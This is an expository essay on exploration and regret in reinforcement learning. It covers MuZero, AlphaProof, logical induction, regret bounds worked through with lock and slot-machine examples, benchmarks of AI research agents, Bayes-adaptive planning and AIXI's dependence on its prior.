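MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go, with a smaller network. It had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs up to ten seconds per move at Go, it still matched AlphaZero, which had a perfect model. On 57 Atari video games, for which it was given no model, MuZero set a new record with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. Longer searches helped much less on Atari than at Go, and stopped helping after about 100 simulated continuations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

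At Go, then, knowing the rules gave AlphaZero no lasting advantage over MuZero. The rules are simple enough to learn from examples, and MuZero had millions of games to learn from because a computer programmed with the rules could generate as many as needed. The environment also gave MuZero the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulated while planning. The comparison therefore shows that computation was the main obstacle in board games. We can't conclude much from it about environments where examples are hard to get, or where the agent can't play again after losing.

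### Proof checkers as environments

Mathematics is an even clearer case of a fully known environment in which almost everything remains to be worked out. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. To an agent, Lean is an environment whose state is the list of claims still to prove. An action is a step of the proof, and the checker either rejects it or returns a new list of claims. The agent succeeds when the list is empty. Because the same step in the same state always has the same result, a finished proof is a fixed list of steps, of the kind described above, that works every time without anyone watching the state along the way.

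Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, trained AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero, to find proofs in Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), they automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal language for the system to practise on. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates millions of variations of the problem, learns from attempting them, and returns to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal.

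### Doubt about what a program outputs

Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from things one already knows. The standard example is an agent that can read a program's code and input but hasn't had time to run the program. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, a mathematician could reasonably think it was probably true, even though it already followed from accepted axioms and no experiment could have settled it. AlphaZero's estimates contain some of this doubt too. It may value a chess position at 0.3, although with perfect play on both sides the result can only be a win, a draw or a loss.

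Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If an agent is certain of some premises, consistency requires it to be certain of everything they imply. An ideal reasoner who has read a deterministic program therefore already knows its output, but a real agent may not. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, defends using logic to study this problem. The MIRI member concedes that advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be built on logic, but argues that any general intelligence will have to handle uncertainty when it can deduce only a small part of what its knowledge implies.

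One natural approach is to train a learner by having it guess which of many mathematical sentences are true and correcting it. The main difficulty, according to Arbital's *Learning and logic*, is that the trainer can only correct guesses about sentences simple enough to check. Training therefore never includes the hard sentences, for which guesses would be most useful.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a theoretical solution, logical induction, in 2016. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true, so a price of 0.8 means a probability of 80%. Each day a slow but reliable process proves a few more sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. The traders are all the programs that can calculate their orders reasonably quickly. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion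 if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This condition forces the reasoner to notice patterns. Suppose some simple family of sentences always turns out to be true, but the proofs arrive slowly. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 0.8, a trader who had spotted the pattern could buy a share in each and gain 0.2 every time. To prevent this, the prices must rise towards 1 before the proofs arrive. If the sentences are instead about digits of π that are far too hard to compute in time, and no quick program can find a pattern in those digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1.

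Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and finds prices at which the traders together can't gain much. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't show whether today's price for a particular sentence is any good. It matters because it proves that a reasoner with limited time can hold sensible probabilities about logic, even about sentences that refer to the reasoner itself.

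### Logic or only learning?

In 2019 Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy debated whether a theory of advanced agents needs logic at all. Demski argued that although an agent ultimately wants reward, it also benefits from learning to predict what it will observe, because prediction gives plenty of feedback and the skill carries over. Demski thinks that logical reasoning plays a similar role, and that an agent can practise it without fresh data by making up its own puzzles. Once an agent understands the rules of chess, its progress is limited by thinking time rather than by a shortage of real games. If it plays well soon after hearing the rules, it has probably been learning from imagined games.

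Kosoy replied that a theory should specify what an agent achieves, not what goes on inside it. The usual standard, a limit on regret, refers only to reward. Models in which prediction helps an agent earn more are easy to give, but Kosoy had seen nothing comparable for logic. An agent also has to learn the rules of chess, so the theory must include the experience from which it learns them. Kosoy warned that without that context, theorists may end up with philosophical questions that make no sense. Demski answered that experience might be enough to teach an agent the rules but not how to play well, and that a theory should explain how thinking makes up the difference.

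Kosoy agreed that computing time is sometimes the real obstacle, and suggested handling it within learning theory. In "Turing reinforcement learning", an agent in an unknown environment can also use a computer to run any program for a limited time. The agent can consider hypotheses such as "this part of the world behaves like the output of that program", and it chooses which programs to run.

Eclipse prediction illustrates how this would work. One program follows the sun, moon and earth step by step under the law of gravity. It is short, so an agent could come to believe in it after relatively few observations, but it might run too slowly to be useful. Another program looks up the answer in a long table of corrections. It is fast, but the table is so complicated that an agent would need centuries of eclipses to learn it from observation alone. With a computer, the agent can use its spare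 time to compare the two programs and learn that they agree. It can then trust the fast program after only a modest number of real observations. Kosoy called the proposal half-baked, but sketched the theorem it should lead to. The number of real observations an agent needs should depend on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the number of computations should depend on the complexity of the mathematical one.

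By this point the disagreement was fairly narrow. Demski and Kosoy both expect capable agents to improve by computing as well as by observing. Kosoy sees a computer as one more thing for the agent to learn about, and thinks formal logic adds little. Demski thinks logical induction changed how one should think about an agent that can't work out everything its beliefs imply, whether or not logical induction improves any bound on regret. AlphaProof practises on puzzles it generates itself, much as Demski imagined, but it improves by ordinary reinforcement learning with a proof checker as the environment, which fits Kosoy's view.

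## What does it cost not to know the environment?

Suppose a combination lock has two buttons and opens after the right sequence of ten presses. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes, all equally likely. An agent that knows the code opens the lock in 10 presses. An agent that doesn't know it needs 37.5 presses on average with one kind of lock, and 5,125 with another that gives less feedback along the way.

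The first lock has a row of lights. A correct press turns on the next light, and a wrong press turns them all off and sends the agent back to the start. At each new position the agent guesses, and half the time it guesses wrong. It then knows that the other button is the right one, so it makes at most one mistake per position. A mistake at position i wastes i presses: the wrong one and the i − 1 correct ones that the agent has to enter again. The successful run takes 10 presses, so the average total is

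10 + ½ × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 10 + 27.5 = 37.5.

The second lock has no lights. The agent makes all ten presses and then finds out only whether the lock has opened. Its best strategy is to try the codes one at a time without repeating any. The right code is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of tries, so the agent needs (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5 tries on average, or 5,125 presses.

If each press reduces the reward by one unit, the agent's regret is 27.5 with the first lock and 5,115 with the second. The agent knows equally little at the start in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the feedback. The code contains 10 bits of information. With lights, every guess at a new position supplies one bit. Without them, the first full try supplies only about 0.011 bits, because the agent could have predicted with near certainty that it would fail. The gap widens quickly for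 longer codes. A 20-press lock takes 125 presses on average to open with lights and about 10.5 million without.

The resets also add presses. If the lights stayed on after a mistake, each wrong guess would waste only one press, and the average would fall from 37.5 presses to 15. An agent with a local simulator has this advantage.

### Ignorance and chance

The lock is deterministic, but many other unknown environments are stochastic, and in those the agent's regret depends differently on the number of steps, T. The table gives the regret of a well-designed agent in each of the four cases.

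| | Deterministic environment | Stochastic environment |
|---|---|---|
| Known rule | None, given enough computing time | None on average, given enough computing time |
| Unknown rule | Stops growing at a fixed total, if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can return to every state | Typically grows like log T in a fixed environment, and like √T in the hardest environment for each T, under the same conditions and with bounded rewards |

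Chance by itself causes no regret, because regret compares an agent with one that faces the same odds and knows them. A gambler who knows the odds will still lose sometimes, but so would anyone else who knew them. In an unknown deterministic environment, an agent can learn what an action does in a given state by trying it once. When results involve chance, one try may mislead the agent, and it can never completely rule out that it was unlucky.

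Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, study the unknown deterministic case. Their agent plays repeated episodes of fixed length. It knows the possible states, the actions and the episode length, but not where actions lead, what rewards they bring or where each episode will start. Their algorithm acts optimally in all but a limited number of episodes. Total regret therefore has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, although the ceiling can be high, as in the lock without lights.

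The condition that the agent can return to every state is essential. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, express it through the "diameter" of an environment. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest expected steps, and the diameter D is the largest of these step counts over all pairs. If some state is unreachable from another, D is infinite and no useful general bound on regret is possible. Episodes that restart automatically serve the same purpose as the ability to return. *Entropic Regret I: Deterministic MDPs*, an essay on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, derives a bound for deterministic environments without restarts, but it must assume they contain no traps. If a lock jammed for good at the first wrong press, an agent that didn't know the code would have one chance in 1,024 of ever opening it.

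### Why the cost never quite stops

Consider two slot machines that pay £1 with probability 0.5 and 0.6. The agent doesn't know these rates, and each play of the worse machine costs it £0.10 on average. After a while the worse machine will look worse, but perhaps it has only been unlucky. If it really paid out at a rate of 0.6, the probability that n plays would make it look like a 0.5 machine is roughly e^(−0.0204n). The constant 0.0204 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution show that they didn't come from another. For these two machines it is

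0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

An agent with T plays ahead of it shouldn't give up on a machine while the chance of being wrong is much greater than 1/T, because the mistake could cost it money on nearly every remaining play. To bring the chance down to 1/T, it needs about ln T / 0.0204 ≈ 49 ln T plays of the worse machine. That comes to about 340 plays and £34 of regret over a thousand plays, and only twice as much, about 680 plays and £68, over a million.

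Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no consistently good learner can do better than this in the long run. With several machines, the minimum regret is ln T multiplied by a sum with one term for each inferior machine. Each term is the gap between that machine's average reward and the best machine's, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their reward distributions. "Consistently good" excludes an agent that always plays the same machine. Such an agent has no regret if that machine is the best one, but otherwise its regret grows in proportion to T.

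Tranos and Proutiere, whose analysis of deterministic environments as graphs gives the best-loop result, extend this kind of bound to an agent that moves between states. In their problem, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, but rewards are random and the agent doesn't know their averages. The environment is stochastic by the table's definitions, because the same action can earn different rewards. It is also only partly unknown. The false hypotheses that the agent has to rule out differ from the truth only in their rewards, so in effect the agent already knows where each action leads and has to learn only the rewards.

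With such a map, the agent's problem resembles choosing among slot machines, where each loop is a machine. Tranos and Proutiere consider the case where a reward depends only on the state the agent moves to and the agent can always stay where it is. In that case, the minimum regret is exactly Lai and Robbins's. They call it surprising that moving around adds nothing to the logarithmic regret. One explanation is that the agent can take many samples at each stop, so the number of journeys can grow much more slowly than the number of samples.

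Agrawal and Jia make the opposite simplification. Their learner knows the rewards but has to learn the transitions (where its actions lead), which they regard as the main source of difficulty. Wen and Van Roy's comments on earlier research support this view. Exploration schemes that rely mostly on random choice can have moderate regret when only the rewards are unknown, but their regret can grow exponentially with the number of states when the transitions are unknown too.

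An agent also doesn't have to learn everything about its environment. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded junction. How the car steers just before the crash slightly affects the damage, but it would need many crashes to learn the best way to steer. It needs only a few to learn not to run the light, and after that it no longer needs to know how to steer in such a crash.

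Earlier bounds roughly added up a term for each inferior action, proportional to log K divided by the reward that the action loses, where K is the number of episodes. Suppose running the light loses 0.5 and bad steering afterwards loses another 0.01. The terms are then proportional to 1/0.5 = 2 for the light and 1/0.01 = 100 for the steering. Dann and colleagues prove a bound in which the steering term depends on the total loss of a route that includes running the light, so it is also small.

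### The hardest environment for the time available

A logarithmic bound describes one fixed environment over a very long run. It can be a poor guide if the agent has limited time and the differences between actions are small. With two slot machines that pay out £1 about half the time, the minimum regret is roughly ln T divided by twice the gap between their rates. Over 10,000 plays, a gap of 0.1 costs about £46. For a gap of 0.01 the formula gives £460, but an agent that played the worse machine every time would lose only £100. At a gap of 0.001 it could lose at most £10. Gaps of intermediate size cost the most, because they take many plays to detect and the losses in the meantime are substantial.

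In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) consider an environment chosen to be as hard as possible for a given number of plays, T. Suppose there are A machines. After T plays, at least one machine has been played no more than T/A times. An average of n results is accurate only to within about 1/√n, so the agent can't reliably tell whether that machine pays 0.5 or 0.5 + √(A/T). If it is the best machine and the agent misses it, the agent loses about √(A/T) per play, or about √(AT) over all T plays.

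With 10 machines and 100,000 plays, for example, some machine has had at most 10,000 plays, so the agent knows its rate only to within about 0.01. Losing 0.01 per play adds up to 1,000. The proof gives a smaller lower bound of √(AT)/24 for A machines and T plays, or about 42 here. Every learning algorithm has some environment where it loses at least that much in total, on average.

In a general MDP with S states, the corresponding lower bound is proportional to √(DSAT), where D is the diameter. The diameter matters, for example, in an environment where the agent earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. In the good state, one action is slightly less likely than the others to lead to the bad state. The agent needs about D steps to return from the bad state, so this small difference in probability has a large effect on what it earns, while the agent gathers evidence about the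 difference slowly.

Agrawal and Jia cite an upper bound from UCRL2, an algorithm published in 2010 whose regret is at most about DS√(AT). This is far above the lower bound. With 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken 16 million steps, so it is uninformative before then. At that point the lower bound is only about 2% of T. Osband and Van Roy conjecture that some algorithm can come close to the lower bound in every environment.

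### Optimism under uncertainty

In a large share of low-regret algorithms, the agent treats anything it hasn't tried enough as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (Yang, Ni and Wang, 2019) gives a short algorithm of this kind for unknown deterministic environments, where each episode has H steps, starts in the same state and yields a reward of at most 1 per step.

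1. For every action that it hasn't yet tried in a given state, the agent assumes a total reward of H, the most that an episode can pay.
2. It plays an episode and always takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It records where each action led and what it earned. In a deterministic environment, one record settles the matter.
4. After the episode it recalculates its estimates by dynamic programming, with recorded results where it has them and the best case everywhere else. Then it plays the next episode.

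The agent's estimates are never lower than the true values. If the agent uses only actions it has already recorded during an episode, it earns exactly what it expected, which is at least as much as the best policy would earn. An episode can therefore cause regret only if the agent tries an action for the first time in some state. There are S × A combinations of state and action, and each such episode loses at most H, so total regret is at most S × A × H.

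On the lock with lights, an agent of this kind makes each of the ten possible mistakes at most once, so it opens the lock within 55 + 10 = 65 presses. That limit includes any unnecessary tests it makes because it hasn't been told that only one button is right at each position. An agent that pressed buttons at random would see the same lights but need 2,046 presses on average.

Wen and Van Roy use a similar example against ε-greedy, a common method in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. The states form a line, the agent can step left or right, and only the right-hand end gives a reward. With 11 states and episodes just long enough to get there, the agent has to move right ten times in a row. If all its estimates start at zero, neither action looks better and it moves at random, so it takes 1,024 episodes on average to find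 the reward. An optimistic agent has only 22 combinations of state and action to try, so it can fail in at most 22 episodes.

In a stochastic environment, one try is no longer enough to learn what an action does. The agent therefore adds a bonus to its estimate for each action, and the bonus shrinks as it tries the action more often. An action that looks mediocre after 5 tries may rank above one that looks slightly better after 500. Much of the research since UCRL2 has concerned the exact size of the bonus. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) uses an especially simple one, inversely proportional to the number of tries. This bonus sometimes leaves an estimate slightly below the true value, but in March 2025 the paper's algorithm had the sharpest known regret bound for environments with finitely many states.

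Optimism isn't always the best design. Dann and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms can't achieve the lowest possible regret, even when transitions are deterministic, unless there is a single best policy. Optimism also depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are reversible, since an optimistic agent will try a dangerous action because it doesn't know what the action does. Alternatives include posterior sampling, in which the agent acts as if an environment drawn at random from those it considers likely were the real one, and Bayes-optimal exploration, in which it uses a prior to calculate the value of each piece of information.

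### What the bounds leave out

Regret bounds measure rewards but not computing time, so an agent with an excellent regret bound could still take impractically long to choose its first action. An agent in an unknown environment has to learn as well as plan, and the planning is no easier, since the optimistic agent above solves a complete planning problem after every episode. Wen and Van Roy mention an earlier algorithm that needs relatively little experience in environments with a compact description but requires solving planning problems that are too hard to be practical.

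The other omission is the effect of the number of states, S. A bound such as S × A × H is reassuring when S is 11, but in a world with billions of states, an agent that has to try everything once will spend all its time exploring. Wen and Van Roy point out that the learning time of algorithms that start with little or no prior knowledge grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

To do better, an agent has to generalise from states it has visited to states it hasn't. Yang and colleagues assume that similar actions in similar states have similar values. Their agent estimates the value of an untried action from the nearest one it has tried, and adds a bonus proportional to the distance between them. It no longer has to visit every state, but it learns much more slowly as the number of dimensions (roughly, the independent ways in which situations can differ) increases. With d dimensions,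 total regret after K episodes grows like K^(d/(d+1)), so the average loss per episode shrinks like K^(−1/(d+1)). To halve that loss, the agent needs 4 times as many episodes with one dimension, 16 times as many with three, and 1,024 times as many with nine. Yang and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm could do much better without further assumptions.

Stronger assumptions greatly reduce regret. If the value of each action is a weighted sum of d known features, an optimistic agent's regret in a deterministic environment is at most H × d, however many states there are. For more general sets of hypotheses, Wen and Van Roy bound the number of bad episodes by the set's "eluder dimension", roughly the number of times new observations can surprise an agent that starts with those hypotheses. This bound holds only if the set contains the truth. They warn that a wrong generalisation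 can turn an optimistic estimate into a pessimistic one, after which the agent may never try the action that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by giving up an assumption only when an observation contradicts it.

In their second experiment, the agent had to balance a pendulum upright despite small random disturbances, which the theory doesn't cover. Their algorithm did orders of magnitude better than a standard method that also generalises but doesn't explore optimistically. Apart from a few such experiments, we can learn little from the theory about agents in environments as large and irregular as a laboratory, so for those we have to rely on measurement.

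### How well AI agents choose what to try

A researcher who chooses an experiment is exploring, and running it takes time, materials or computing. *RE-Bench* (2025) compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended tasks in AI research. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The models in that comparison are now old, and the tasks tested programming as well as the choice of experiments.

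*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two skills. The model or person being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for everyone. The test had eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt could use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared how much chip time a model and the best human attempt at each task needed to reach the same score.

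The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models' scores at the end of an attempt improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models therefore find good solutions much sooner, but the quality of their final solutions is not improving any faster than before.

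Feedback made a difference, as it did with the lock. In the main test, models could see a score for each solution they tried. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant, because there were so few tasks. The experts had worked with visible scores, so comparing the models with them underrates the models. In almost every run with hidden scores, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test.

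The models were weaker at dealing with chance. In the strongest human attempts, people first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the result varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Repetition would be unnecessary in a deterministic environment, but training neural networks involves random choices, so an agent that never repeats a run can mistake a lucky result for progress.

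More thinking seems to replace some experiments, since an agent that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Opus 5.0 became more efficient as it generated more text between experiments, and when allowed the most text, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that had already been run. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

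The experts in *TasteVal* were exploring too, so these figures don't measure regret. A model that is 2.3 times as efficient as an expert could be close to the best possible strategy or very far from it. The tasks also have quick and reliable scoring, which Jaffe and Sherburn say may make the models look better than they would in most research.

Laboratory biology gives slower and less complete feedback. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent receives the evidence that a laboratory had at some point and must commit to the next step. Graders apply 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Five agents attempted each task once. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, and the worst met 18%.

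Reilly and colleagues, whose company created the test, report that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. They seem to have had more trouble deciding what to ask than understanding the answers. The scores may understate their ability, though, because the criteria reward agreement with the laboratory, and a different experiment might have been just as informative.

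## Can a prior turn an unknown environment into a known one?

An agent with a prior can treat its own ignorance as part of its environment by adding its current beliefs to the state and calculating how each possible observation would change them. It knows the rule of this larger environment completely, so it can decide what to try by planning alone. However, the probabilities in the larger environment come from the prior, so an agent with a bad prior can do badly even if it plans perfectly.

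### A safe option and an unknown one

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of T rounds. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.6. The other either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers these equally likely.

An agent that always plays safe earns 0.6T. If it tries the unknown option in the first round, it earns 0.5 on average in that round and finds out what the option pays. Half the time it can then earn 1 in each remaining round, and otherwise it goes back to earning 0.6. Its average total is

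0.5 + (T − 1) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8T − 0.3.

When T is at least 2, this is more than 0.6T, so a far-sighted agent tries the unknown option. A short-sighted agent, which considers only the next reward, compares 0.5 with 0.6 in every round and never tries it. Over 100 rounds, the far-sighted agent earns 79.7 on average and the short-sighted one earns 60.

An agent that knew the option's reward from the start would earn 0.8T on average. The far-sighted agent, which doesn't know the reward at the start, earns 0.3 less on average however long the game lasts, because it has a one-half chance of giving up 0.6, and only in a single round.

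If the game has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per round, the experiment is worthwhile when γ is above one third. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) makes the general point that an agent with a low discount factor has little reason to explore, because it places little weight on the rewards its discoveries would bring.

### Beliefs as part of the state

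Let b be the agent's probability that the unknown option is the good one. It starts at ½ and moves to 1 or 0 after one try. The agent can therefore plan as if it were in an environment with three states, b = ½, b = 1 and b = 0. Trying the option at b = ½ leads to b = 1 and a reward of 1 half the time, and to b = 0 and no reward otherwise. Unlike the original environment, this one is known. It is also stochastic, although the original was deterministic, because the agent can't predict what it will learn.

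Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe the general construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b gives a probability b(M) to each MDP M that might be the real one. If the agent takes action a in state s, it averages over those MDPs to get the probability of each next state:

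P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ_M b(M) × P_M(s′ | s, a).

When the agent sees s′, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

b′(M) = b(M) × P_M(s′ | s, a) / P_b(s′ | s, a).

Both formulas use only things the agent already has. It can therefore write down a Bellman equation, the equation that dynamic programming solves, in which the value of a state is the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of whatever follows:

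V(s, b) = max_a Σ_s′ P_b(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′, b′)].

Here r is the reward for the step. If the agent doesn't know the rewards in advance, s′ includes the reward it received, so that the agent learns from the reward too.

In the example, with n rounds left and no discounting, the equation becomes

V_n(½) = max{0.6 + V_{n−1}(½), 0.5 + ½V_{n−1}(1) + ½V_{n−1}(0)}.

An agent that knows the option is good can earn V_n(1) = n, and one that knows it is bad can earn V_n(0) = 0.6n. Working upwards from one round gives V_1(½) = 0.6, V_2(½) = 1.3 and V_3(½) = 2.1. These values match 0.8T − 0.3 for T ≥ 2.

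The equation has no separate term for exploration. Trying the unknown option is worthwhile because it may lead to a belief from which the agent can earn more reward. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, conclude that for an agent of this kind, the problem of learning is the same as the problem of planning.

### Planning over beliefs is hard

An agent that knows an environment may still be unable to plan in it, and belief states make planning much harder. Asmuth and Littman point out that the number of belief states grows exponentially with the length of the history. With two slot machines that either pay or don't, 20 plays have about 1.1 trillion possible histories. The agent can reduce these to 1,771 cases by recording only how often it has played each machine and how often each has paid, but in an MDP it needs a count for every possible transition, and the number of combinations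 soon becomes unmanageable. With more complicated priors, even calculating the probability of the next state can be too hard, because the agent has to average over every MDP it considers possible.

Programs therefore estimate the values by simulation. One method builds a tree of possible futures, trying each of A actions C times at every step for d steps. The tree has about (A × C)^d branches, however many states the environment has. That is useful when there are infinitely many belief states, but with 4 actions, 5 samples of each and 10 steps, the tree still has about 10 trillion branches. Asmuth and Littman's program expands only the branches that look promising and uncertain. This doesn't help in the worst case, and they give the example of a combination lock, where the program may have to simulate every possible code.

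The 2012 program by Guez and colleagues saves computation by not applying Bayes' rule inside simulated futures. It can do this because it draws an MDP at random before each simulation, in proportion to the MDPs' current probabilities. It then plays out an episode in that MDP and uses the total reward to adjust its estimates for the actions taken. With unlimited simulations, its choices converge on the best plan for its prior. In a standard maze task with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, it averaged a total reward of 965, compared with 671 for the best of three rival programs and 241 for Asmuth and Littman's.

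Thompson sampling needs less computation. It is a form of posterior sampling in which the agent acts on one MDP drawn from its beliefs, without considering what it might learn. Guez and colleagues show that this can be slow. In their example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and knows that there is a reward at one end, but not which. If it draws a new MDP at every step, it is as likely to turn round as to continue. If each end is 10 steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach one, while an agent that plans ahead keeps to one direction and takes 10.

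### Best according to the prior

The policy that solves the Bayes-adaptive MDP earns the most reward on average if the real environment is a random draw from the prior. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, warns that this policy may not be the best one for the environment the agent is actually in.

The prior can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent in the first example considers the unknown option only 1% likely to be good. Trying it is then worthwhile only if the game lasts at least 149 rounds. In a game of 100 rounds the agent always plays safe, and if the unknown option was in fact good, it earns 40 less than it could have. More data corrects a prior only if the agent's actions produce the relevant data. Here they don't, because the safe option pays 0.6 whether or not the unknown one is good, so the agent never discovers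 its mistake.

### AIXI and the choice of prior

One way to avoid an arbitrary prior is to include every environment that a computer could simulate, as Hutter does in AIXI, his model of an ideal learner. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, halving the weight for each additional bit. AIXI then plans over its beliefs with unlimited computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though some other agent may do better in any particular environment.

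The length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because changing the language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of language can matter greatly for AIXI, because some languages produce a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy one chooses.

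Leike and Hutter start with a policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once AIXI departs from it. Suppose the prior gives this environment 99% of the probability and leaves 1% for all others. While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their shares. If average reward lies between 0 and 1, AIXI can expect at most 0.01 from departing, since only the environments in the 1% could reward it. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In a test that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, fewer than it would get by guessing.

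*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action at all.

Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the language and some ordinary reference language can each imitate the other with a short program makes the result depend on the reference language, and may not exclude much. The language behind the 99% prior needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary one can also imitate it with a short program if the policy is simple.

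They also review the standards by which researchers had called AIXI optimal.

| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward under a universal prior | No agent earns more when the prior weights the environments | AIXI meets it for its own prior, but can score close to the minimum under another |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Every policy meets it |
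| Strong asymptotic optimality | In every computable environment, the agent's prospects approach the best possible | No agent can meet it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The same, but only on average over time | AIXI fails, but an agent that explores more can meet it |

Pareto optimality does not distinguish between policies, because the set of environments is so large that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two different policies, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the moment they differ, and another does the reverse, so neither policy is at least as good as the other in every environment.

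AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, though not of the actions it avoids, as long as its prior includes the true environment. A Bayesian agent also approaches the best possible performance in MDPs where every policy keeps reaching every state, provided the agent's planning horizon keeps growing. In other environments, the usual remedy is to make AIXI explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling. But Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good goal, because reaching it can require experiments that the agent expects to be disastrous.

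### When the true environment is not in the prior

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents therefore assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a positive probability.

Demski and Garrabrant explain a guarantee about an agent's predictions that holds even if none of its hypotheses is true. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the agent always gives the data at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the hypothesis gave them. On the standard logarithmic scale, the agent's predictions can therefore be worse than that hypothesis's by at most about 10 bits in total, however long it runs. This guarantee covers only predictions, and the results about AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

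Good predictions may not be enough, as a coin example shows. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%, and starts by thinking them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the agent would pay nearly 60p for a bet that pays £1 on heads and is worth 50p. If the tosses continue for ever, the lead will keep switching between ten heads and ten tails, and the agent will repeatedly become almost certain of a false hypothesis.

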